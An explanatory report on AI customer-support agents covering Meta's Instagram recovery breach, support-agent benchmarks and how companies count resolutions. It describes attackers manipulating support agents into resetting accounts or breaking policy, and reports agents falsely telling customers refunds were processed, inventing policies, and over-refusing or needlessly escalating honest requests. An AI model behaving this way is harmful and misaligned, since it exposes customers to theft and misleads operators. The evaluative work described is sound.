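The direct call also takes the least effort of the tests in the table. Ruling out a rare error by a language model takes hundreds of attempts, but code that never compares the addresses fails every time, so a single attempt reveals it. Covering every route is harder. Meta located the faulty check in one "recovery entry point" on Instagram and promised to review similar processes across its platforms, which suggests that different ways into account recovery did not all share the same check. A passing test at another entry point would have missed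 the fault.

The model would still need testing after the check was repaired. A support agent that resets passwords safely may still reveal a private phone number, or tell an owner that her account is secure when it isn't. A team that finds a stolen account should first determine whether the model requested an action it shouldn't have, and then whether the code allowed one it should have blocked. Either failure can occur without the other, but only the failure in the code explains how the thief got in.

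### Why outsiders had six weeks

The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May. Meta has not published daily figures, and the true pattern may have been very uneven, with a few thieves at first and a rush at the end.

Even the starting date is uncertain. Tangermann cites Telegram messages, seen by 404 Media, that suggest the flaw had existed for several months. Isaac and Tan write that the hackers discovered it in May, but a photo caption with their article gives the date as March. The date in the Maine filing is the best available because Meta could consult its own logs, but it may be only the date of the earliest theft Meta could identify.

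The thieves had a financial reason not to report the flaw to Meta. They say the stolen usernames could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total. A report might have earned them a bug bounty, which is a company's payment for news of a flaw, but it would have stopped the thefts. Krebs on Security dates the spread of the method across Telegram channels to 31 May, the day Meta says it discovered the vulnerability. Hackers were also defacing prominent accounts that weekend. The timing suggests that Meta learned of the flaw from publicity rather than its own monitoring, though Meta hasn't said how it found out.

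Meta had advertised monitoring that should have helped. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* quotes a March post in which the company said its AI could prevent a takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits together, though each looks harmless alone. Many of these thefts involved a changed password, and thousands also a changed username. Perhaps the system gave resets less scrutiny because they came from Meta's own support tool. In the tool's records, a theft would have looked much like a successful recovery, in which a locked-out customer asks for a link, uses it and does not complain.

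A much simpler alarm might have worked sooner. The software could have counted the reset links it sent to addresses not on the account, a number that should have been close to zero. But engineers rarely build an alarm for something they believe the code already prevents, and Meta presumably believed its code prevented this.

Account owners could also have warned Meta. Wong noticed repeated reset requests and then a password change she had not made. But 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that people whose accounts had been stolen said they could not escalate the problem to a human. If their complaints ended with another automated reply, Meta missed information that could have led it to the fault.

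### After the shutdown

On 31 May, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every unused link that the faulty code had produced. It also required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to reset their passwords. Stone said publicly on Monday, 1 June, that the company had fixed the issue. On Tuesday, more users reported losing access, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. These reports don't prove that the fix failed. Some owners may have only just discovered an earlier theft, and Meta's security check could have locked others out. Sellers of stolen names also had a reason to exaggerate their supply.

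Shutting the tool also hurt honest users. In December 2025 Meta reported that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in relative terms that year in the US and Canada, and it credited AI with part of the gain. It did not publish the rate itself, so the rise could be from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. Customers had wanted better help for years. The *Isgur v. Meta complaint* (2024), a proposed class action, alleges that Meta did nothing for people who lost hacked accounts after it cut its support staff in 2022 and 2023.

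Meta promised Nebraska that it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced a relaunch. An undated Meta product page, which may predate the breach, describes secure password resets as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram". Meta paused only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and left its other AI support products running, according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw.

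No lawsuit or regulatory penalty over the breach seems to have become public either, though ClassActionU, a website that recruits clients for lawyers, has invited victims to join a possible class action. Meta was required to notify the states, so its letters to them are not evidence that any state opened an investigation. Regulators can take a long time over such cases. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million over a breach of about 29 million Facebook accounts, more than six years after the company reported it.

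## How benchmarks test support agents

A benchmark for support agents simulates a company on a small scale. Its makers write the policy the agent must follow, fill a database with invented customers and orders, and supply the functions the agent uses to read and change records. In most recent benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer, with private instructions about who the customer is, what they want and what they know. When the conversation ends, a program checks what the agent did. Because no real money or accounts are at stake, the makers can run the same case as often as their budget allows.

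Many later benchmarks follow the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and has a simulated shop with 115 tasks and a simulated airline with 50.

### One refund task, from the first message to the score

GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, one of the shop's customers. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. GPT-4's instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

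The simulated customer opens by asking for the return and the exchange together. The agent finds her account and then her order, which has arrived. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she can't have both. The agent should look up the prices and tell her that the return would refund her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64. She chooses the return. The agent should ask her to confirm, and then call the return function with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. The software marks the order "return requested", and the simulated customer ends the conversation.

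The scoring program now checks whether the database is identical to the one that a correct return would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is the product of the two. An agent that exchanged the chair, refunded a different card or did not mention the $41.64 would score 0. Extra look-ups do not lower the score, because they leave the database unchanged.

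An agent can still get full marks after breaking the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that if it returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, the database would look the same. The agent would also score 1 if it invented an answer, such as a promise that a courier would collect the bottle from her home, a service the shop doesn't offer.

This kind of scoring needs tasks with exactly one correct result. The makers ran each shop task more than 40 times, inspected those the agent rarely solved, and reworded instructions that allowed more than one outcome. The simulated customer can hold back a fact that the agent has to ask for, so some ambiguity remains in the conversation. But when the policy doesn't settle a dispute, as might be the case with the mid-month upgrade, there is no single correct database to compare the result with. The simulated customer can also break its instructions.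 *ARGUS* (2026) found that, with ordinary simulators, this happened in 48 to 61% of apparent successes.

### What pass^k measures

An agent may complete a task correctly on one attempt and fail on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task.

Suppose the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of those attempts, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes. The estimate for the task is

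C(c,k) / C(n,k)

and the benchmark's score is the average of this over all tasks. With three successes in four attempts and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, and three of them contain two successes, so the estimate is 50%. Simply squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%, which is too high on average because it allows a single successful attempt to count as both members of a pair.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Another agent also averages 90%, but it always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on each of the others. Its pass^8 is

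(1 + 0.8⁸) / 2 ≈ 58%

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight tries, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, the lowest value possible with that average. A larger gap above that minimum indicates that failures are spread more unevenly across tasks. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

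Newer models show the same unevenness. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash three times through 555 business tasks. It succeeded 85.5% of the time on average and solved 78.2% of the tasks in all three runs. If every task had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved only about 63% in all three. The unevenness is fairly good news for an operator, who can look for the kinds of request that keep failing and send them to a person. That would be much harder if errors fell evenly on all requests.

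A customer who writes once faces the average success rate, not pass^8. The stricter number matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

### The τ-bench family in late 2026

The newest version, τ³-bench, dates from 18 March 2026, according to Victor Barres, one of its developers. An intermediate version from June 2025 let the simulated customer, as well as the agent, use tools, for example to change a phone setting when a phone company's agent asks. The 2026 version adds an imitation bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The agent must find the right ones, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed transaction, it may have to find the dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

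On Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. When the testers supplied exactly the documents each task needed, the score rose only to about 40%. Better search would therefore have removed about a fifth of the failures, and the rest came from misreading the rules or carrying them out wrongly. A later Sierra post, which discusses Claude Opus 4.7, put the remaining room for improvement at about 63 points, which implies a best score of roughly 37%.

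By late 2026 the best score had doubled since launch. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, puts Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Gaps this small are weak evidence of which model would make the best support agent. All three still fail about half the tasks, though the tasks are much harder than most questions a help centre receives.

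The new version also tests telephone agents on calls with accents, background noise and callers who interrupt. At launch, the voice agents solved 26 to 38% of tasks under these conditions, while text agents that could reason before replying solved about 85%. Many of the voice agents' failures came from identity checks, because one misheard letter in an email address can stop the agent from finding the account.

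Scores on the older tasks require more careful interpretation because the answer keys were often wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answers and contradictory policies, so an agent could lose points for doing the right thing. Sierra's 2026 release corrected many of these faults, partly with fixes from Amazon and Anthropic.

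### Checking the steps as well as the result

An agent can skip a safeguard and still leave the database in the correct final state. For example, a lender may require an identity check, a credit check and a risk assessment before it approves a loan. If the agent skips the risk assessment and approves an applicant who would have passed it, the final database is the same, but the next applicant might be one who would have failed.

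JourneyBench scores the steps an agent takes. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) drew the procedures of a shop, a lender and a phone company as flowcharts and derived 703 test conversations from them. A single missing, extra or misplaced tool call gives the conversation a score of 0. If the sequence is right, the score is the share of details, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly. This is much stricter than τ-bench, where a needless look-up doesn't lower the score, and an agent can lose points for harmless caution.

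In some conversations, a tool failed or the customer could not supply a required fact, and the agent had to stop at the right point. GPT-4o, with the whole procedure in its instructions, scored 0.87 when everything worked, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when a fact was missing. When the researchers used ordinary software to track the procedure and show the model only the current step, the scores were 0.87, 0.86 and 0.53. With this help, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored better overall than GPT-4o did without it.

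Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design for its own clients. They tested only models from 2024, so a current model may need less guidance. JourneyBench also doesn't measure escalation, firmness or false claims by the customer.

CRM-Agent-Bench combines both approaches. It comes from Salesforce, Fin's owner, and tests changes to business records in nine areas of work. Customer support accounts for 125 of the tasks. Each task has its own list of checks, which may cover the tool calls and their order, the reply, and which records should and should not change. The agent must pass every check.

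In one run, the agent placed a $15.50 order twice. Its reply was fine, and it had called the expected functions in the expected order. The mistake showed only in the records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. In the four systems Banerjee and colleagues examined this way, grading the replies alone would have overstated the success rate by about 11 percentage points.

The sixteen systems passed between 64% and 84% of all tasks. Customer support was the hardest area for every system, with an average pass rate of 56%. The next hardest, travel, averaged 77%.

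The results on firmness are mixed. In 165 tasks, the policy forbade some action or protected some record. Agents respected these limits in 91.2% of attempts but fully passed only 66.8%. The failures were usually because agents didn't do something the policy required. The check for forbidden actions is strict, since it counts an action even if the software blocks it. Some tasks involve hostile or ambiguous requests, but the main results don't report these separately or give rates for escalation or false claims.

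### Judging what the agent tells the customer

An agent may invent a policy without changing any records, so a benchmark has to judge the agent's words to detect it. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a benchmark, OlaBench, built from customer-service data at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A thousand of its conversations test for statements that could harm the company, such as excessive promises or admissions that the platform is liable. Another thousand test for invented facts and misuse of retrieved information.

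| Model | Risky statements | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.5% | 26.1% |
| ByteDance's OlaMind | 8.7% | 19.7% |

The conversations concentrate on situations where such mistakes are likely, so these are not error rates for ordinary customers. The graders are also language models. The one for hallucinations agreed with human experts 82.6% of the time, which is too low to distinguish 16.5% from 20.1% with much confidence. OlaMind's low rate of risky statements is less impressive because ByteDance used the benchmark's risk test to reward the model during training.

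The list of risky statements reflects the company's interests. An admission of liability counts as a failure, but a customer whose parcel the platform lost might call it honest. A promise the company can't keep is bad for both sides, as when Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a refund that the airline's policy didn't allow.

OlaBench does not separately score whether an agent stays firm under pressure or how it handles false claims by the customer. Gao and colleagues report only one result on escalation: in a live trial, OlaMind reduced transfers to human staff by 6.6% while the number of resolved issues rose. Fewer transfers are an improvement only if the agent could solve the cases it kept.

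### Escalation when the customer changes

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests escalation more directly. It gave 20 models 132 customer-service cases, each with a written policy. In 34 cases, the agent must escalate. In 12, the customer misremembers a fact, and in 10, the agent must verify the customer's identity before acting. In most of the others, the agent must approve or refuse a request by applying a rule.

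The benchmark runs each case with eight customer personalities. For example, one customer gives up early, one wants reasons, and another asks several questions at once. It also runs each case three times with a neutral customer, for a total of 1,452 conversations per model. To pass, the agent must look up the required records before deciding, make the right decision, and end the case according to the policy.

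| Model | All cases | Must escalate | Customer misremembers | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 94% | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 56% | 52% | 21% | 95% |
| MiniMax M3 (reasoning off) | 23% | 17% | 9% | 35% |

The best models escalate reliably when the customer cooperates. In the cases that require escalation, the agent must refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. But when the customer gives up early and says "never mind" after the refusal, many agents end the conversation without finishing the other steps. Across the 14 models with full records, completion of these cases fell from 71.6% with the neutral customer to 47.7% with the one who gives up early. A support team that wants to hear about these cases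 would miss many of them, though one could defend an agent that takes "never mind" at face value.

The customer who wants reasons causes the opposite error, a needless handover to a manager. In one case, the agent correctly restores a service that the company had removed by mistake, and the customer asks why it was removed. The only explanation in the record is that the removal was an error. Three of the 20 models told her this and closed the case, as the policy required. The other 17 passed it to a manager. In comparable cases, needless handovers rose from 3.8% with the neutral customer to 31.2% with the customer who wants reasons.

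An agent fails the case if it promises to escalate but never files a ticket. The test can't show whether anyone would answer the ticket, because the simulated company has no staff.

Deng and colleagues selected cases and personalities that had affected results in a pilot run, so the effects they found are probably larger than those in everyday support. Scores also depend on the format for calling tools. Muse Glimmer 30B completed only 36% of the cases, largely because it often announced a look-up without writing the text marker that would trigger it. In CRM-Agent-Bench, which has a more conventional tool interface, the same model scored 68% on customer support, the highest of the sixteen systems. A company that chose a model using only one of these benchmarks could easily misjudge it.

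### Mistaken and insistent customers

GLM 5.3 Flash's failures with customers who misremember a fact usually happened because it refused as soon as the record contradicted the customer, before looking up her membership level as the policy required. So this weaker model's low score is mostly not a sign that it believes whatever customers tell it. With the neutral customer, it made the right decision in 32 of 36 such conversations.

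Agents were more credulous when a customer corrected herself. One customer personality states a fact, begins to doubt it, and wants the agent to check. Where the policy required a look-up, agents checked the record and reported what it showed in 86% of the scored conversations. Where it did not, they did so in only 26%, and in the rest they tended to accept the customer's new version and move on. Tiernan Ray got a similarly easy concession from OpenAI's support agent, but here the customer was changing her own story.

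A customer who became annoyed after a refusal lowered completion by only half a percentage point on average. No personality raised the rate of wrong decisions above 11.5%, compared with 8.3% for the neutral customer. However, these customers are all honest, and none is trying to get something the policy forbids.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested eleven telephone agents with callers who falsely claimed that somebody had already verified their identity. The agents handled 29 of 33 such calls correctly. They were much worse at keeping information confidential, passing only 11 to 13 of 33 calls in each of the three scenarios that tested this. An agent can refuse to act on the account and still reveal something that helps the caller pass the next identity check.

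### Simulated customers who try to break the policy

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with customers who try to talk them out of a policy. The agent works for an imitation shop, has 33 tools, and receives a written policy that explicitly forbids what the customer wants. The customer, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, sees neither the policy nor the tools. It has a plausible story, adapts to the agent's replies, and persists after a refusal.

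Each hostile task has at least one honest counterpart. In one hostile task, the customer asks for a refund on a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the required approval. In the honest version, she asks for the refund on a gift card already in her account. An agent that refused both requests would be secure but would fail to help the honest customer.

The table shows the share of hostile tasks each agent failed. In the first column, the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared strategy. In the last column, ordinary software also ran checks before each change to the records.

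| Model | No strategy | Persistent persuasion | Persuasion, with software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 35% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 37% |

These percentages overstate how often the customer got what the policy forbade, because they also count agents that refused a request the policy allows. In some tasks, the simulated customer makes such a request after its other attempts run out, and an agent that has become too cautious to grant it fails. The sample is also smaller than it seems, because the researchers made the roughly 150 tasks behind each column from 17 stories by changing names, orders and amounts. On a harder set of tasks, the average failure rate across the six models rose from 39% to 56%.

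The software checks reduced the average from 39% to 31%, a smaller improvement than one might expect from the Instagram breach. The checks had access only to the database, earlier tool results and the proposed action, so they could miss violations visible only in the conversation. They also can't make an agent finish the permitted part of the job.

The researchers also tried a second language model that read the whole conversation before allowing a change. It reduced failures slightly more, to 30%, but made the agents worse at helping honest customers. To measure this, Hashemi Rad and colleagues score each safe refusal in proportion to the agent's success on the matching honest tasks, so an agent that refuses everybody scores 0. The software checks raised this score by 8.6 points on average. The second model raised it by only 2.0 points on average, and lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6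 Sol.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) adds dishonest callers to the simulated bank from τ³-bench. Refusing a request is not always enough, because the right response may be to escalate the case to an employee. The agent must then give the correct reason, since a wrong one can mislead the employee. In a preliminary test with one run per task, four agents stayed secure in 49 to 65% of 107 cases.

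## How companies measure their own support agents

Unlike benchmark makers, a company that runs a support agent has real customers' messages, in the proportions in which they arrive, and records of what happened afterwards. OpenAI and Fin have described how they use this material to test their agents, but they have published much more about their procedures than about the results.

### Testing a change before and after release

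In 2024 Fin's engineers tried to improve their support agent by letting it read the whole conversation instead of a summary of the customer's problem. The agent then began to make false promises, such as telling customers it had processed their refunds. Fin noticed this through its hallucination judge, a language model that checks whether the sources support each answer. The company blocked the release and spent about two months on new instructions and further tests.

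Every change to Fin first goes through a backtest. Engineers run a few thousand past conversations through the current version and the new one, and compare the replies. People read some of the replies, and language-model judges grade the rest on whether the sources support the answer, whether the agent followed its operator's instructions, and whether it escalated when it should have. No customer receives these replies, so a bad one does no harm, but a backtest can't show how a customer would have reacted.

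Fin runs A/B tests, in which software randomly assigns live conversations to the old or new version of its support agent. Pedro Tabacof, a machine-learning scientist at Fin, told the podcast The Experimentation Edge that the company runs one to two dozen of these tests at a time. He guesses that Fin adopts the change after 20 to 30% of them.

The judges make mistakes too. A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, so Fin combines models from different developers and relies on averages. Staff who labelled a sample by hand found that the judges had been too harsh about whether Fin followed instructions. After a release, judges and people keep checking live conversations, and a new kind of failure becomes a case in the next backtest. Companies that use Fin can now do much the same, according to Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases*. They can turn a flagged conversation into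 a script for a simulated customer, and the agent fails the test if it misses any one of their criteria.

OpenAI's support staff flag good and bad conversations, which become test cases. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it runs these tests continuously on its live agents, using classifiers to grade tone, correctness and compliance with policy. For Presence, OpenAI describes simulated conversations before release, and graders that check the outcome, tool use and the decision to escalate. After release, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, reviews live sessions and proposes changes, which staff test against the current version before approving them.

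These procedures are sensible, and Fin's caught a serious fault in the refund example. The companies publish much less about their results. OpenAI's 2025 account contains no figures on quality. In its launch post for Presence, OpenAI says that the phone agent met or exceeded the standards for human staff within weeks, but gives neither the standards nor the scores. Fin reports that its average resolution rate rose from about 30% in early 2023 to 76%, and the share of positive customer ratings from 57% to 75%. Its account of the method gives no hallucination rate, although Fin measures one in its experiments.

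Tests before launch don't always predict what happens with real customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated and live results at the bank Nubank. At the company T-Tech, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues trained one version of an agent to imitate human operators' replies (*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 2026). A judge preferred this version to their final one in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but with real customers it closed 78.6% of conversations without a person, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Resemblance to a good employee was evidently a poor measure of what the T-Tech team wanted, while Nubank's simulations may have been closer to the real task.

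### How Fin counts a resolution

The resolution rate is the share of support conversations that a company counts as solved without a human. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines it as

(confirmed resolutions + assumed resolutions) / conversations in which Fin was involved

A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "OK thanks". It is assumed when the customer leaves without asking for more help or complaining about the answer, and 24 hours pass in silence. Silence after a clarifying question doesn't count as a resolution. If the customer writes that the answer didn't help and then leaves, the conversation counts as "deflected" but not as resolved.

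Fin charges the operator $0.99 for each resolution. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin counts a resolution and charges for it even when the customer finds the answer frustrating and leaves. It doesn't charge if it detects the frustration and escalates. It also cancels the resolution, even in a later billing period, if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

An employee's reply doesn't cancel a resolution if the customer has already had an answer and hasn't asked for more help. Intercom told customers the opposite at an event in May 2025 and corrected itself after bosbeest (2025) raised the matter in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Fin can also record a resolution when a customer has asked for a person. According to Sher, this happens, and Intercom charges for it, when the operator has set Fin to collect information before a handover and the customer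 stops replying after Fin asks for details.

The resolution rate also depends on its denominator. Fin counts as "involved" only in conversations it had an opportunity to resolve, which excludes customers who ask for a person before stating their problem and topics that the operator always sends to staff. An older definition divided by every conversation in which Fin took part. If Fin took part in 1,000 conversations, had no chance to resolve 100 of them and resolved 600, its rate would be 60% by the old definition and 67% by the new one. The definition used for each figure isn't stated, so some of the rise from 30% to 76% could come from this change, though it is unlikely to explain most of a rise that large.

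### The same 1,000 conversations at 40%, 70% and 85%

Suppose 1,000 customers write to the support agent at Tern, the imaginary transcription company. 400 customers confirm that the agent solved their problem, and 300 stop replying after an answer. Another 150 reach a person, and the last 150 ask for a person but never get one.

| What Tern counts as resolved | Conversations counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
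| The customer confirmed a solution | 400 | 40% |
| The customer confirmed a solution or fell silent | 400 + 300 | 70% |
| No person took part | 400 + 300 + 150 | 85% |

Fin's definition normally gives 70%. The 85% is also accurate as the share of conversations that ended without a human, but it includes every customer who asked for a human and didn't get one. It would rise to 100% if Tern dismissed its support staff, because no customer could then reach a human.

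None of these rates shows how many customers Tern helped, mainly because nobody knows what happened to the 300. Some will have used the answer to fix their problem and closed the window, and others will have given up. Customer ratings can't show how many did each, because so few people leave one. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) examined roughly 70,000 support conversations, of which customers had rated only 5.55%. Tone was not much help either, because the most common tone, neutral, covered both satisfied customers and customers who still had a problem.

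Even the 400 confirmations are uncertain. When Fin's agent began making false promises about refunds, positive feedback rose. Tabacof called the increase massive and attributed much of it to the hallucinations. A customer who is told her refund is coming will thank the agent, and she won't learn otherwise until she checks her bank statement. About half of the gain remained after Fin corrected the instructions.

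### What payment per resolution rewards

At Fin's list price, Tern would pay $396 for the 400 confirmed resolutions and $297 for the 300 silent customers. Fin therefore charges for customers who go silent, even though their silence doesn't show whether they were satisfied.

Charging this way still has advantages over charging for messages or software licences, which would bring in money even if the agent solved nothing. Tabacof argues that a better agent benefits the customer, the operator and Fin. He also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Fin acknowledges that making humans harder to reach could raise the resolution rate but would lower satisfaction. It therefore monitors customer ratings, complaints and hallucinations, and reports holding back changes that clearly raised the resolution rate but made handovers worse.

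Ratings are a weak safeguard, though, because they can change for reasons unrelated to solving the problem. When Fin slowed its agent down, positive feedback rose. Tabacof's best guess is that customers thought the agent was working harder. In another of the company's tests, a friendlier greeting raised the share of positive ratings from 72.8% to 78.4%, according to a reply on Intercom's forum.

The operator has some reason to check the bill, but perhaps not much. At 99 cents, a customer who leaves quietly usually costs the operator less than an employee's time would, at least until she cancels her subscription. She has the most to lose from a false resolution, but she is not a party to the contract that defines one.

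### OpenAI's phone line

OpenAI's best-known figure about its own support comes from its phone line, which runs on Presence. The launch post and a later help page, OpenAI's *AI phone support*, describe rather different services at the same US phone number.

| Date | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | The agent verifies callers, uses their account records and takes approved actions. It "now resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance". Handoffs to humans fell by 15 percentage points in 10 days. |
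| 6 September 2026 (last updated about 29 August) | The line handles routine questions, account support and troubleshooting. It cannot connect callers to a live agent, submit a report, start an escalation or account review, or guarantee a follow-up. |

The limits were the same in a copy of the page from 30 September, in which OpenAI also warned callers not to assume that a call had created an escalation. They were still there in early December, within a day of OpenAI updating the page, so an outdated page is an unlikely explanation.

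The simplest explanation is that the service changed. Handoffs can fall only if there are some to begin with, so the line probably could transfer callers in July, and OpenAI may have removed this option in August. Presence allows handoffs to people, and OpenAI says the arrangement varies by deployment. Alternatively, OpenAI may have used "handoff" loosely, to mean sending a caller to the chat on its help site. A person may join that chat if the bot can't resolve the problem, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*. In that case, both descriptions could have been true on the same day.

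OpenAI has not defined "resolves", so the meaning of the 75% depends on whether the line could transfer callers. If it could, the figure may be the share of issues that never went to a person, like Tern's 85%. That share would include callers who hung up in frustration. If the line could not transfer anyone, every call would end without human assistance, so a figure below 100% would mean that OpenAI also judged whether the agent had solved the problem. By that stricter measure, 75% would be a rather good result.

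On either reading, the figure describes the phone line before late July. It doesn't cover chat or email, where Vladimir Iglovikov wrote about a grant without success, or show how callers have fared under the limits on the help page. The 15-point fall in handoffs is even harder to interpret. Better answers would reduce handoffs, but so would a stricter rule about who gets one, and either change could happen in ten days. If OpenAI did remove transfers in August, handoffs fell to zero because callers could no longer reach a person.

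### Anthropic's results with Fin

The published figures on Fin, Anthropic's support agent, come from two undated case studies by its supplier, Intercom. According to one, Fin resolved 36% of the conversations it took part in at its launch in 2024 and 50.8% about a month later, when it was taking part in 96% of Anthropic's conversations. Multiplying the last two figures gives a resolution rate of about 49% across all conversations. The other case study gives a resolution rate of 57% after roughly a year, with 40,000 to 50,000 resolutions a month.

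Those numbers imply that Fin took part in about 70,000 to 88,000 conversations a month and failed to resolve 30,000 to 38,000 of them, which left a lot of work for a small team. The unresolved conversations don't mean that Fin is a bad agent, since Anthropic's customers include developers with hard technical problems. The figures are also old, because the 57% resolution rate predates Fin's switch to its own answering model in March 2026, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a newer rate. Salesforce gave 76% as the average across Fin's customers in September 2026, but that average can't be used as Anthropic's rate.

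Neither case study separates confirmed resolutions from assumed ones, and the difference could be large at a company that gives free users almost no access to a person. A free user who knows this has little reason to ask for a person, and if she leaves after an unhelpful answer, Fin counts her conversation as resolved. Fin can miscount paying customers in the same way. If Nick Vecchioni had given up after Fin sent him the wrong refund form, Fin would have counted his billing dispute as resolved after a day without a reply.

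Anthropic's staff review unanswered questions every week, and one week of concentrated work on Fin raised the resolution rate by 10%. But Fin classes a conversation as unanswered only if the agent replied that it had no answer or the customer left before getting one. This review would therefore miss invented answers like the one Cursor's agent gave about devices. Staff may catch such mistakes in other ways, since they also use Claude to summarise conversations and find gaps in the help articles.

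### Customers who go elsewhere

An agent's figures don't capture the dislike of customers who avoid it. Bengal (2026) reported this problem in *Customer behavior changing to avoid Fin*, after his company had used Fin for about a year. Support cases fell at first. Then calls and emails rose for two or three months, while the number of chats stayed level even though the company was adding users every week. People who had been customers for more than three years used Fin about 30% less than newer customers.

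Bengal concluded that people were actively avoiding Fin. He may well be right, but his numbers could have other explanations. Long-standing customers probably ask harder questions, and he later found that some users couldn't open Fin at all because of their browser or network settings. He didn't report the most important figure, which is how many of the callers had tried Fin first.

The resolution rate can even rise when customers avoid the agent. If 100 of the 150 Tern customers who asked for a person and didn't reach one phone the company next month instead, the agent resolves 700 of 900 conversations, or 78%, without helping any more customers than before.

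Fin's correction for returning customers doesn't catch these people either. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), someone exploring a product for auditing resolutions pointed out that Fin cancels a resolution only when the customer reopens the same conversation. An email three days later starts a new conversation, so the resolution stands. The replies suggest that the problem may be small. One participant, who had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month, typically found only a handful of false resolutions and mostly blamed customers who had ignored good advice or disliked a correct answer. This is one unnamed team's judgement of its own agent, but it is a reason not to assume that most silent customers are unhappy.

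### Measures that would show more

Repeat contacts are a good first measure, because customers whose problems remain often come back. Osmundsen (2026) asked Intercom for this measure in May 2026, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, and the company marked it as released in June. Fin's version divides the returning conversations by all conversations, so the result looks better than many readers would expect. If 140 of the 700 customers whom Tern counts as helped start a new conversation within a day, another contact has followed one in five resolutions. Fin's report would show 12%, because it would divide 140 by all 1,140 conversations.

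T-Tech published repeat contacts alongside its automation rate, the share of conversations closed without a human operator. Its new agent answered questions about a programme that rewards customers for inviting friends. In an eight-day test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, Stoianov and colleagues compared it with the older scripted bot:

| Measure | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
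| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The new agent closed four in five conversations by itself, but almost three in ten contacts were followed by another within two days. Some of those customers must have had a new question. Repeat contacts also fell, whereas they should have risen if the agent had closed more conversations by frustrating customers until they gave up. Together, the figures are much better evidence of improvement than the automation rate alone.

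Fin could easily publish how many cases are reopened, since it already deducts them from its bills. That count would include answers that seemed right until the customer tried them, but it would miss customers who came back through another channel. A company can find those customers by matching email addresses and phone numbers across all its channels, then reading a sample to separate old problems from new ones.

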